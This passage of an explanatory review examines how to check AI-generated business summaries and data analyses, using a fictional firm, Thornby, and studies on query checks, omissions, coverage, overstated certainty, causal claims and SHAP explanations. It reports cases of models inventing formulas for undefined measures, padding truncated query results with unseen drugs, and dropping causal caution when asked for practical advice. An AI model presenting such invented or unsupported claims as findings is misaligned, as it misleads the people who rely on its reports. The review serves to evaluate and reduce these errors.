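| Retrieved descriptions of tables | 0% | 62% | 53% / 25% |
| Business definitions | 50% | 68% | 35% / 33% |
| GROUND: definitions, access rule and checks | 95% | 100% | 0% / 0% |

### Whether the checks caused the improvement

The comparison favours GROUND because only GROUND received the rule for which rows each user could see. The other systems received the user's identity but not the rule, and still lost marks for breaking it. The missing rule probably lowered their accuracy too, since a national total is a wrong answer to a regional manager's question. On the dealer data, the system with business definitions broke the access rule on 35 questions and returned wrong values on 41, so the missing rule may account for most of its errors.

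Pillai concludes that definitions are not enough and that software has to enforce the access rule. However, the checks rarely had anything to correct. GROUND revised its query on only 9 of the 82 questions that needed a query. It gave correct values for 78 of them, compared with 41 for the system with definitions alone, so at least 28 of the 37 extra correct answers must have come from first drafts, which were written with a fuller prompt. Pillai did not test a system with the same prompt but no checks, which would have been a fairer comparison.

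Another problem is that the reference queries for 70 of the 100 dealer questions were generated from GROUND's own definitions. Pillai also scored violations with the same checks that GROUND uses to revise its queries. A query that has passed those checks cannot fail them in the scoring, so the zero violation rates are largely a result of the design.

The vehicle-safety test partly addresses this objection, because Pillai wrote its 40 reference queries by hand. GROUND gave correct values for all the questions in the first run and for 97.1% in each of three later runs with the same model. The other systems still lacked the access rule, so this test can't separate the effect of the checks from that of the prompt either.

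Pillai also wrote 40 adversarial questions about the vehicle-safety data and tried them on four models. Sixteen asked for plausible measures that nobody had defined, such as an "injury rate". GROUND never omitted a required filter or broke the access rule with any of the models, but Claude Opus 4.8 invented a formula for year-over-year change in all three runs instead of declining to answer. The software can check a query against a rule, but it relies on the model to detect that a measure has no definition.

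The weaker models gained no accuracy on these questions. GPT-5.2 gave correct values 60% of the time with GROUND, compared with an average of 61% for the two systems without definitions. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 25% and 32%. Fewer of these models' queries ran under GROUND, perhaps because the long prompt made the task harder. The rules did prevent some dangerous errors by these models.

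On the dealer data, GROUND used five times as many tokens per question as the model with only the list of tables, 10,714 compared with 2,140. Most of the increase comes from the long prompt, which is the same for many questions, so storing the processed prompt for reuse would reduce the cost. The average response time rose less, from 6.1 to 7.8 seconds.

For Thornby, the evidence is stronger for written definitions than for a revision loop. Checks are still worth having, because a program can reliably detect a missing filter with little computation. The database, rather than the model, should control access to confidential rows, which it can do by running each query with the permissions of the person who asked.

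Fixing some mistakes requires a clearer question. GROUND got three dealer questions wrong because they didn't give a year. It used the year to date, while the answer key used 2025. Thornby's system could ask the user for a missing period or state in the answer which period it used.

### Putting the figures into sentences

A correct figure can still go wrong in the writing, as when Thornby's first summary turned 0.5 percentage points into "0.5%". The safest method is to let software fill computed values into fixed slots in a sentence that a person has written:

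> Revenue {rose/fell} {change}% in the {quarter} quarter, to £{revenue}m. Gross margin {rose/fell} {change} percentage points, to {margin}%.

The program calculates (48.2 − 50.6) / 50.6 = −4.7%, chooses "fell" because the result is negative, and removes the minus sign. The words "percentage points" are part of the template, so no model can change them. Someone has to decide how to handle cases such as a change of zero, and set a rule for rounding. If the unrounded margins were 30.94% and 31.36%, the rise would be 0.42 points, which rounds to 0.4, but a reader subtracting the published 30.9% from 31.4% would get 0.5.

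Fixed sentences become monotonous, and nobody can write one for every situation. In a looser version, the model writes the text but uses named slots, such as {gross_margin_q3}, in place of numbers. Software fills in the slots and rejects any draft with a digit outside them. The model then cannot alter a figure, but it can still put the third-quarter margin in a sentence about the second quarter. To prevent this, the software can insert the label with the value, as in "gross margin of 31.4% in the third quarter". The check for digits misses quantities written in words, such as "nearly doubled" or "a fifth of revenue".

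Software can choose the facts as well as fill in the values. Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, built a dashboard for mental health clinicians that combines notes and conversations with survey scores and data from phones and wearable devices. For three types of fact, statistical rules search the numbers:

- **Comparison:** a test of whether values differ between two periods, such as before and after the last appointment.
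- **Trend:** a test for a steady rise or fall, with further checks for cycles and stability.
- **Outlier:** a search for unusual spikes or dips after removing the trend and any regular cycle.

A model looks for two other types of fact, extremes and differences between dates, using a tool that reads the values directly from the data. Each fact then fills a template. The template for an extreme is "The {e} reached its {a} value of {v} on {t}", where the slots hold, in order, the measure, "max" or "min", the value and the date. A similar rule at Thornby could produce "Gross margin increased from 30.9% in the second quarter to 31.4% in the third" without a model.

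In MIND, however, models combine the template sentences into broader insights and paraphrase them for readability, so errors can return. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning may shift at this stage. They add a button that opens the underlying charts and notes, but it helps only if busy clinicians click it.

Sixteen clinicians tried MIND on simulated patients and compared it with a dashboard that showed the same data in separate tabs. On a seven-point scale, they rated MIND 5.75 for revealing hidden insights and the other dashboard 3.93. They rated the two almost equally for trustworthiness, at 5.93 and 5.87. The study supports the narrative layout but can't show whether templates reduce errors, because it measured opinions and both dashboards generated their facts the same way. Thornby should keep the template sentences for its main figures and let a model write only the text around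 them.

### Claims that the data cannot support

Some systems let an agent explore a database and report whatever it finds interesting. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DDR-Bench, which covers hospital records, data from wearable devices and the accounts of US companies. An agent receives the name of a patient, user or company, but no question. It runs its own queries, decides when to stop, and writes up its insights.

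The researchers sampled 1,850 of these insights and compared each with everything the model had received, including the query results. They looked for true facts that the model could not have derived from that material. The share of insights with such a fact, averaged over the three databases, ranged from 0.61% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.69% for Qwen3-Next. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which uncovered the most facts in the main test, had a rate of 4.08%.

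These rates are per insight. If errors are independent, a report of 20 insights has between an 11.5% and a 69% chance of containing at least one such claim. The check also leaves out false statements. In a separate review of failures, the researchers found that some models mistook a falling trend for a rising one.

In the company accounts, models often attributed a change in the figures to a real event, such as an acquisition, that was not in the data. A reader who recognises the acquisition may therefore think the analysis is good, even though the model never checked whether the acquisition caused the change. Pillai's list of errors in business reporting also includes unsupported causes.

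The model made a more dangerous error with the hospital records. Some queries used LIMIT, an SQL command that caps the number of rows returned, so the model saw only part of a patient's medication list. It then added other drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the same condition. The added drugs in the sample happened to be correct, but a reader could not have distinguished them from the drugs in the query result.

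The same could happen with Thornby's contracts if a query returned only the first 50. The model might describe them as the complete list, or add a customer from another document. Software can prevent this by counting all the matching rows and putting "50 of 83 contracts shown" beside the list, in a slot the model cannot edit.

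## Finding what a summary leaves out

A written summary has no total, like a database's count of contracts, to show that something is missing. Even Thornby's corrected summary leaves out the contract ending in January without indicating the omission.

A checker looks for hallucinations by searching the source for support for each claim in the output. An omission leaves no claim to test, so the checker has to start from the source, decide which facts the reader needs, and look for each one in the summary. In Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues' (2026) *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, an expert called an answer about testing a microphone array "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main test, which had produced most of the lessons. A director who reads a summary instead of the source papers cannot notice such a gap.

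Models that judge other models' output also struggle to find omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes of medical consultations and made copies in which one fact was missing, added or altered. A judge model then scored each note against the transcript. The researchers measured how often the faulty copy scored lower than the accurate note, counting ties as half, so random guessing would give 0.5. Across eight versions of the judge, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. Telling the judge to look for missing information did not solve the problem. The two versions that caught about 40% of the omissions also flagged about a third of the accurate notes.

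Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one worked better. The most sensitive version caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission, so it still missed most of them, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. The list has to be selective because no real note includes everything. A crude version with about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. The study's lead author works for a company that sells evaluation tools.

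### Coverage of the facts a decision needs

Coverage is the weighted share of required facts that a summary states correctly. If fact *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and *cᵢ* is 1 when the summary states it correctly and 0 otherwise, then:

coverage = Σ *wᵢcᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Thornby's board is deciding whether to lease a second warehouse. In the table, a fact has a weight of 3 if it could change that decision by itself, 2 if it affects the size or timing of the lease, and 1 if it helps to interpret the other facts.

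| Required fact | Weight | In the first, faulty summary? | In the corrected summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest customer's contract ends in January 2027 | 3 | No | No |
| That customer provides 22% of revenue | 3 | No | No |
| Revenue fell 4.7%, to £48.2m | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Gross margin rose 0.5 percentage points, to 31.4% | 1 | No, wrong unit | Yes |
| A delayed shipment may partly explain the fall in revenue | 1 | No, hedge missing | Yes |
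| **Coverage** | **10** | **2/10 = 20%** | **4/10 = 40%** |

The source supports every claim in the corrected summary, but the summary's weighted coverage is only 40%. Without weights, it would score three out of five, or 60%, which would make the missing contract look like a minor gap.

A summary can have a high weighted average and still omit an important fact. Suppose the list contained the two facts about the customer, each of weight 3, and 30 facts of weight 1. A summary that missed only the contract's end date would score 33/36, or 92%. Thornby should therefore reject any summary that lacks a fact of weight 3, however high its coverage.

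The importance weights need a written rule because people and models disagree about which details matter. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of medical details without a written rule, the models' agreement was 0.177 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models reached 0.662 with a written rule.

A company can build coverage into the way it produces a summary:

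1. **Write the required facts from the decision.** Before opening the papers, someone who understands the decision lists what would make the board sign, wait or refuse. These start as questions, such as "When does any contract worth over 10% of revenue end?"
2. **Set the length.** It should leave room for the answers and their caveats.
3. **Draft.** The model receives the papers and the questions. If the papers don't answer a question, such as how full the present warehouse is, the summary should state that.
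4. **Test each fact separately.** A person or a second model marks it as present, altered or absent, and quotes the sentence that contains it.
5. **List what was left out.** A line under the summary might read, "Not covered: staffing, supplier payments, results for Thornby Ireland."

Starting from the decision can reveal gaps in the papers as well as in the summary. A list made from the papers won't include the warehouse's spare capacity if no document mentions it. The closing line also helps, because a director who cares about Thornby Ireland learns not to rely on the summary for information about it.

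Customer support teams can use much shorter lists. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a check with three yes-or-no questions: Do the notes cover the customer's issue? Do they record what the agent promised? Are they true to the conversation? On 522 cases, a judge model based on GPT-4o matched an expert auditor's answers better than human annotators did on almost every measure, and worked about 15 times faster. The same short list works across support calls because nearly every call needs the same facts, whereas a board needs a different list for each decision.

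Another way to decide what matters in a meeting is to use human-written minutes as the standard, as the guidelines for *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) do. If the minute-taker left out the length of the meeting, it counts as unimportant, even if a generated minute reports it correctly. This gives annotators a consistent rule, but anything the minute-taker overlooked also counts as unimportant. The study also gives a reason to require a quoted sentence in step 4. When both human annotators agreed and the judge model disagreed with them, 87–94% of the judge's errors were too generous.

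### Length, coverage and the chance of an error

A longer summary can include more of the required facts, but also more errors. The table again assumes that each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong and that the summary gives Thornby's facts in order of weight.

| Claims in the summary | Coverage if all are correct | Chance of at least one wrong claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.0% |
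| 2 | 60% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 80% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 33.2% |

The first five claims each add coverage, but the next 15 add none and more than triple the chance of an error. A word limit without a list of facts gives a worse tradeoff between coverage and error risk, because the model may use the space to cover the margin and the shipment and leave out the contract.

### Omission rates in medical summaries

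Clinical records are the best-studied case. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed written comments by ten physicians on 147 summaries of patients' notes. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information five times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the summarised notes.

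These counts record what physicians chose to comment on and are not error rates. Nobody checked every claim against the notes, so some hallucinations may have gone unnoticed. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output. In another 27 comments, physicians complained about technical limits like this one, which a current model would largely remove.

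*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reports how often each kind of error occurred. Pairs of emergency doctors compared 100 GPT-4 summaries with the original notes and found omissions of relevant information in 47% and hallucinations in 42%. Those rates are close, and two details of the method affect the comparison. First, the researchers put claims that contradicted the notes in a separate category, "inaccuracies", and found them in 10% of summaries. Thornby's definition of hallucination includes these claims, so under it the figure would be between 42% and 52%. Second, 15 of the hallucinations arose because GPT-4 filled in words blacked out to protect patients' privacy, which would rarely happen with a board paper.

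Longer summaries were no more complete in that study. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a median of about 370 words, compared with 235 for GPT-4, but omitted relevant information in 50% of its summaries and hallucinated in 64%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the weaker model, so length may not have caused these errors.

Both studies used models from 2023, so their percentages are a poor guide to a business system. How the systems were set up is more relevant. Kahl and colleagues' tool used one fixed prompt for emergency and primary care doctors, who need different information. Williams and colleagues told GPT-4 to add nothing to the notes but did not list what a summary had to contain. A company that asks for "a summary of the board papers" also leaves the choice of what to include to the model.

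People leave things out too. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found a material discrepancy with the transcript in every one. Missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies in the one collection for which they give a breakdown. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary above a colleague's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because the AI had not omitted important information. A fair test of Thornby's system would therefore apply the same fact list to summaries that Thornby's staff wrote.

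### Company reports and earnings calls

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to Thornby's problem. The study used 300 management discussions from the quarterly reports of large US companies and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present results to investors. GPT-5.4 mini summarized each text in less than 5% of its original length. Two other models then read either the full text or the summary and rated the company as a negative, neutral or positive investment.

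The models' view changed for 31.5% of the reports and 24.9% of the calls when they were given the summary instead of the full text. It changed for only 7.0% of reports and 5.7% of calls when they were given the same full text again, so most of the changes came from the summaries.

To find out why, the researchers split the texts into single facts and sorted them into headline results, context (such as caveats and comparisons) and boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the reports but only 9% in the summaries. For the reports, when a summary had changed the view, adding the missing context back restored the original view in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when the same number of boilerplate or random facts was added. Lost context therefore explains some of the changed views, but most stayed changed even with the context restored.

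Longer summaries did not solve the problem. On 150 of the documents, the researchers varied the limit from 5 to 40 bullet points, and even at 40 the view changed far more often than on rereading. Rewording the prompt helped more. When they told the model to keep each important point together with its comparison or caveat, without making the summary longer, the rate of changed views fell from 31.5% to 21.2% for reports. It fell only from 24.9% to 22.1% for calls, where the summaries had already kept more of the context. The researchers also had two models write summaries and an agent choose between them after checking their disagreements against the source. This lowered the rate to 19.5% for reports and 19.9% for calls, but the further improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance.

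No human investor took part, and a changed view is not necessarily a worse one, since the full text may have misled the model. Some changes may also come from false claims in the summary rather than missing facts. But the test is easy to repeat. Thornby could ask a model several times whether to lease the warehouse, first with the full papers and then with only the summary. If the answers differ more between the two versions than between repeated runs on the same version, someone should check what the summary left out.

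### Dropped qualifiers and over-general conclusions

Pawar and colleagues class a dropped qualifier as a hallucination, but it is also an omission. Checking a summary against a list of required facts will reveal the omission only if the list includes the qualifier. If the list just says "a delayed shipment affected revenue", Thornby's faulty sentence about the shipment would pass.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for three ways a summary can make a conclusion broader than it was in the source. The examples apply them to Thornby.

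| Change | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A counted group becomes a whole class | "Nine of 12 branches sold fewer drills" | "Branches sell fewer drills" |
| A past result becomes a present one | "Gross margin rose in the third quarter" | "Gross margin is rising" |
| A finding becomes advice | "Builders ordered less" | "Thornby should cut its range for builders" |

One study compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. For abstracts, the odds of finding at least one broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. For full medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, while the odds for Llama 3.3 70B's summaries were 39 times as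 high as for the abstracts.

ChatGPT-4o drew broad conclusions in 65% of its summaries of medical abstracts when simply asked for a summary, and in 80% when also told to avoid inaccuracies. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves contained such conclusions. A general request for accuracy evidently does not make a model keep details such as "nine of 12". The researchers classified conclusions by their wording and did not judge whether the evidence justified them, so some may have been reasonable.

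All ten models are now old, but newer ones have a related fault. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. The models were rewriting sentences rather than summarising articles, so this is not a replication. Another model judged whether each rewritten sentence sounded more or less certain than the original. Certainty changed in 37.5–64% of the paraphrased scientific findings, and in up to 75% when the models rewrote them as news. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. These judgments are partly subjective, since human annotators agreed only weakly on the same task (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25).

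The fault can accumulate when text is reworded repeatedly. When the Claude model paraphrased medical sentences, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. A board paper is also reworded repeatedly if a model summarises a branch report, a manager pastes the result into a memo, and another model summarises the memo. Thornby should give the model the original reports wherever possible.

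The two studies conflict on whether it helps to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks among likely words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the likeliest word, which is what a temperature of 0 does, made summaries less faithful to the source's level of certainty. The studies used different models and tasks, so a company can't assume that either setting is safer for its own papers.

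Specific questions are more promising than a general request for accuracy. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes questions about whether a summary omits words such as "may" or "suggests", and whether it presents a preliminary finding as established fact. Thornby's checker could apply both questions to every required fact that is hedged in the source.

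### Learning what matters from past summaries

Writing a list by hand works for a quarterly board meeting but not for thousands of documents a day. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, built a detector that learns importance from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past. It works in three steps:

1. **Training.** A model compares each sentence in a patient's notes with the clinician's summary and labels whether the summary reflects it. A smaller model then learns to predict those labels. The data came from 5,000 hospital stays and 2.9 million sentences.
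2. **Ranking.** For a new patient, the smaller model ranks every sentence by the probability that a clinician would have included its content.
3. **Checking.** A large model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the top 100 sentences. The detector reports those it does not cover.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten possible omissions that OmitEHR ranked highest for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 (56%) as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71 (28%). They agreed on at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. A rival system that used a large model to judge importance did worse, and both clinicians confirmed 17 of the omissions it reported. OmitEHR took under 20 seconds and cost at most $0.13 per summary.

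These results show how often a reported omission is real, but not how many omissions the detector misses. To measure that, clinicians would have had to read the complete records, about 580 sentences per stay. The clinicians also saw a short AI-written explanation of each sentence's background, which may have made some omissions look more important.

A bank with thousands of past credit memos could train a similar detector, but Thornby has produced perhaps 40 quarterly summaries in ten years, which is far too few. The method also repeats omissions in past summaries. If they never mentioned when contracts end, the detector would rank Calder Homes's end date as unimportant.

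### Changing a fact to see whether the summary depends on it

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, start with a fact that somebody has already chosen and test whether a summary contains it. They replace the fact in the source and measure how much less likely the unchanged summary becomes. For a source *X* and a summary *S* of *T* tokens, the average log-likelihood is:

ℓ(*S* | *X*) = (1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*sₜ* | *X*, *s*₁ … *sₜ*₋₁)

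Here *p* is the probability that a model gives to each token of the summary after the source and the preceding tokens. If *X′* is the source with the fact replaced, the effect of the change is:

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X′*)

The omission score is −Δ, averaged over several replacements if available. A higher score suggests that the summary omits the replaced detail. Suppose Thornby changes "January 2027" to "June 2029" in its papers. A summary that gives the January date now conflicts with the source, so its average might fall from −1.20 to −1.32, a score of −0.12. A summary that never mentions the contract might fall only from −1.10 to −1.11, a score of −0.01.

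The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained a fact that the other left out or blurred, for example by replacing "nearly three quarters" with "a large share". Across four openly available models, the probability that a randomly chosen summary with an omission scored higher than a randomly chosen complete one was 0.764 to 0.825 with up to three replacements per fact, and 0.713 to 0.779 with one, where 0.5 is chance.

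Some of that success came from wording rather than meaning, because replacing a phrase with a synonym also changes a summary's likelihood. In one example, changing "simple" to "straightforward" in the source reversed which summary seemed to contain the fact. When the researchers subtracted the average effect of such paraphrases, the result fell to 0.591–0.624 on the 76 pairs with usable paraphrases. This range is best compared with the single-replacement figures, though those cover all 80 pairs. An automatic audit found construction faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, but excluding them barely changed the main result.

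The method requires someone else to choose the facts, and it needs access to the probability of every token. Once Thornby has put "the largest customer's contract ends in January 2027" on its list, a person can more simply look for that sentence in the summary. An automatic check of the text may still miss blurred details. Given the same facts from the meetings, the best text-based checker in the study scored only 0.640, though it was a small model and the study did not test current large ones.

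## Explaining why a result changed or a recommendation was made

A summary can include every required fact and still leave Thornby's directors asking why. They may want to know which figures changed, what real-world events changed them, or why software recommends a smaller order of drills. A model can answer all three questions equally fluently, but each answer needs different evidence to be reliable.

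| Question | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| What changed in the figures? | The figures for both periods and a rule for dividing up the difference |
| What caused the change? | Evidence of what would have happened without the supposed cause |
| Why did the system recommend this? | A measurement of how each input affected the system's output |

### Splitting a change into volume and price

Thornby sold 500,000 units at an average of £101.20 in the second quarter and 482,000 at an average of £100 in the third. Revenue is units multiplied by average price, so software can split the £2.4m fall exactly:

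- lower volume, valued at the old price: 18,000 × £101.20 = £1.82m;
- lower price, on the units still sold: 482,000 × £1.20 = £0.58m.

Another convention is to value the lost units at the new price, which gives £1.8m for volume and £0.6m for price. The results differ by £21,600, which is the £1.20 drop in price multiplied by the 18,000 lost units. The accounts don't determine whether that amount belongs to volume or to price, so Thornby should choose one convention and state it in the report.

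The average price can also fall when no individual price has changed. Suppose Thornby sells only hand tools at £50 and power tools at £150, and changes neither price. If sales of power tools fall from 256,000 to 241,000 and sales of hand tools from 244,000 to 241,000, the average price still falls from £101.20 to £100. The £0.58m then comes from a shift towards cheaper products, and an explanation that attributed it to discounts would be false.

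A model that has only the totals might write:

> Revenue fell £2.4m because weak demand from builders cut sales by 18,000 units. Thornby also had to discount to stay competitive, which cost £0.58m.

The numbers are right, but the totals show nothing about builders, discounts or competition. With the operations manager's memo as a second source, a supported version would be:

> Revenue fell £2.4m. Thornby sold 18,000 fewer units, which accounts for £1.82m of the fall at second-quarter prices. The average price per unit fell by £1.20, which accounts for £0.58m. The sales figures do not show why customers bought less. The operations manager thinks a delayed shipment may partly explain the fall.

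*OR-License* (2026), which tests models on practical planning problems, includes a prompt with useful rules for such answers. The model must distinguish between established statements, statements that the stated rules imply, and theories that still need testing. It can name a "main cause" only if it has evidence for the ranking as well as for the cause. Adding "possibly" does not make a wholly unsupported explanation acceptable. "Price cuts by a rival possibly hurt sales" would therefore break the rules, while the manager's theory can stay because the memo supports it as a theory.

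### Evidence for a cause

To show that the delayed shipment reduced sales, Thornby needs to estimate what it would have sold if the shipment had arrived on time. Branches that the delay didn't affect can serve as a comparison group. Suppose the delay left four of its 12 branches short of stock, and these four had sold 133,000 units in the second quarter. Their sales then fell by 8%, while sales at the other eight fell by 2%. If all the branches would otherwise have followed the same trend, the delay reduced sales at the four branches by 6%, or about 8,000 units. That leaves 10,000 of the 18,000 lost units unexplained. The estimate is too high if some customers went to another branch instead, because their purchases would have raised the comparison group's sales.

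An experiment is stronger evidence because the branches that get the treatment are chosen at random. Thornby can't rerun the delay, but it could cut the price of drills in six randomly chosen branches and compare those branches with the other six.

Sometimes the only evidence for why a result changed is a documented event that happened at the same time. *DataSage* (2025) describes an agent that noticed a sharp drop in sales in northern China in early February and attributed it to random variation. The drop coincided with the Spring Festival, a national holiday that disrupts trade, so the agent had overlooked a possible cause rather than inventing one. Timing alone is weak evidence, because other things happen in the same week. A similar drop during the festival in earlier years would make the explanation much stronger.

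When people make a change, the company can record the reason at the time. A model can then look up the reason, which is much safer than inferring it from the figures. According to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025), Microsoft uses a model to compare successive versions of its hardware demand plan and write an email report on the differences. The report names the person who made each change and the input that led to it.

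### How models handle causes in business data

Models can recognise weak causal evidence, but they often don't mention the weakness when someone asks for advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) uses six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI, each with a correlation too weak to establish a cause, for example because there was no control group. A response counted as cautious only if it acknowledged this, named a specific problem with the evidence and suggested how to check.

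The four models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, were cautious in 91.7–100% of responses when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in 6.7–18.3% when it asked for practical advice on the same data. Among the practical prompts that asked for a recommendation or a rationale, only one response in 200 was cautious. A director's request for "reasons we can give the board" is much closer to these prompts than to the academic ones.

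A short follow-up asking the model to reconsider its judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships" brought the rate back to 71.4–100%. Thornby could add this step to every draft that explains a result. However, withholding judgment was the right response in all six scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether the same follow-up would also make a model withhold judgment when the evidence does support a cause.

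Labels can also influence a model's answer more than the data does. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) reports a test in which models received identical health data about a drink. They described the drink as beneficial when it was named "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was named "UltraSugar", even when the data indicated the opposite. The models are now old, but the test is easy to repeat. Thornby could replace "delayed shipment" with "event A" in a table and check whether the model still gives it as the cause.

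Newer models still have trouble finding how one variable affects another. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted patterns in public datasets and let six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, analyse them with Python. The models correctly answered 83.8% of questions about faulty data, but only 41.9% of questions about how the variables shaped the outcome, such as which one had an effect that rose to a peak and then declined. The score on these questions rose to 68.0% when the researchers supplied summaries and fitted effects precomputed by software. A company can therefore improve a model's analysis by running standard statistics first and giving the model the results. However, a fitted effect is still a pattern in the data and does not prove a cause.

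Results can also vary between runs. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a simulated supply chain in which some suppliers delivered poor goods, which reduced later sales. Models had to identify the responsible combinations of supplier and product from data on orders, deliveries and sales that had no column for quality. The score was the number of combinations the model correctly named, divided by the number that appeared in either its answer or the correct answer. If four combinations are responsible and a model names three of them plus one that is not, it scores 3/5, or 0.6.

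The best of 15 configurations, GPT-5.4 with its highest reasoning setting, averaged 0.87. Most of the others varied too much between runs for a company to use unsupervised, even when their average looked acceptable. Thornby should run such an analysis several times before blaming a supplier, and treat a name that appears in only some runs as a lead to investigate.

Letting a model run experiments helps only if it chooses good ones. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 15 experiments to diagnose why output has dropped in a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or data centre. The agent can change any of about 25 controls and measure the results on 400 units. It passes if its fix recovers at least 90% of the possible improvement and its account of the cause is largely right. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

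Nearly every attempt to fix a system with two independent causes failed. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix for 6% of these systems and Claude Opus 5.5 for 2%. A fall in sales can easily have two causes, such as a late shipment and a slowdown in building work. The test is harder than most business questions in one respect, because the researchers assigned the controls' effects at random, so the models couldn't rely on general knowledge of greenhouses or data centres.

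A low hallucination rate for a database tool may not cover its explanations of why a result changed or a recommendation was made. Pillai's list of errors includes unsupported causes, such as blaming staffing for a fall in revenue, but the six categories in GROUND's headline results exclude them, and the test does not cover causal diagnosis. GROUND's zero rates therefore apply to its queries and don't show whether any reasons a model adds to the answer are reliable.

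### Measuring what drove a recommendation

Why software made a recommendation is easier to establish, because the software's owner can change the inputs and observe the output. Suppose Thornby's stock system uses a statistical forecasting program rather than a language model. The program forecasts sales of 1,000 drills in an average month but 900 in January, so the system recommends a smaller order. The forecast depends on three inputs, or features: recent orders from builders, whether Thornby plans a promotion, and the month.

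SHAP, a widely used method of feature attribution, divides the difference of 100 drills among the features. It starts from the average forecast and adds the features one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's SHAP value is its average effect on the forecast:

φᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*f*(*B* and *i*) − *f*(*B*)]

Here *n* is the number of features, the sum covers all *n*! possible orders, *B* is the set of features added before feature *i*, and *f* is the forecast with only those features known.

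Suppose the promotion adds 100 drills to the forecast if the program does not yet have the builders' orders, but only 60 once it has them. With three features there are six possible orders, and the promotion comes before the builders' orders in half of them. Its SHAP value is (3 × 100 + 3 × 60) / 6 = +80. The full attribution might be:

| Feature | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Builders' recent orders are low | −120 |
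| A promotion is planned | +80 |
| The month is January | −60 |
| **Total** | **−100** |

The same averaging would split Thornby's revenue neutrally, halfway between the two accounting conventions, attributing £1.81m to volume and £0.59m to price.

SHAP values describe the program and can be badly misleading about the world. Jia and colleagues recount a well-known case in which pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Researchers attributed this to earlier intensive care and more aggressive treatment. A program trained on those records could treat asthma as a sign of low risk, and SHAP would correctly show that asthma had lowered the predicted risk. If a hospital concluded that asthma protects people and gave these patients less care, it would endanger them. Similarly, the SHAP value of +80 for Thornby's promotion does not prove that the promotion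 will sell 80 more drills.

### Putting attributions into words

Few directors can interpret a table of SHAP values, so companies may ask a model to turn it into prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested this on 400 unfavourable decisions, such as refusing credit or denying a promotion. The prompt contained the person's details, typical values for people who were accepted, the predicted risk, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. Another model then extracted the claims from each explanation, and the researchers compared them with the original values.

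| Model | Correct direction of effect | Correct feature value | Correct order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 98.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 99.8% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 95.0% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 92.9% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 95.5% | 72.5% |

These rates are per feature, so if errors are independent, about 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations would reverse the effect of at least one of the three features, compared with 64% of GPT-4o mini's. It would therefore be a mistake to choose a cheap model because the task looks like simple rewording.

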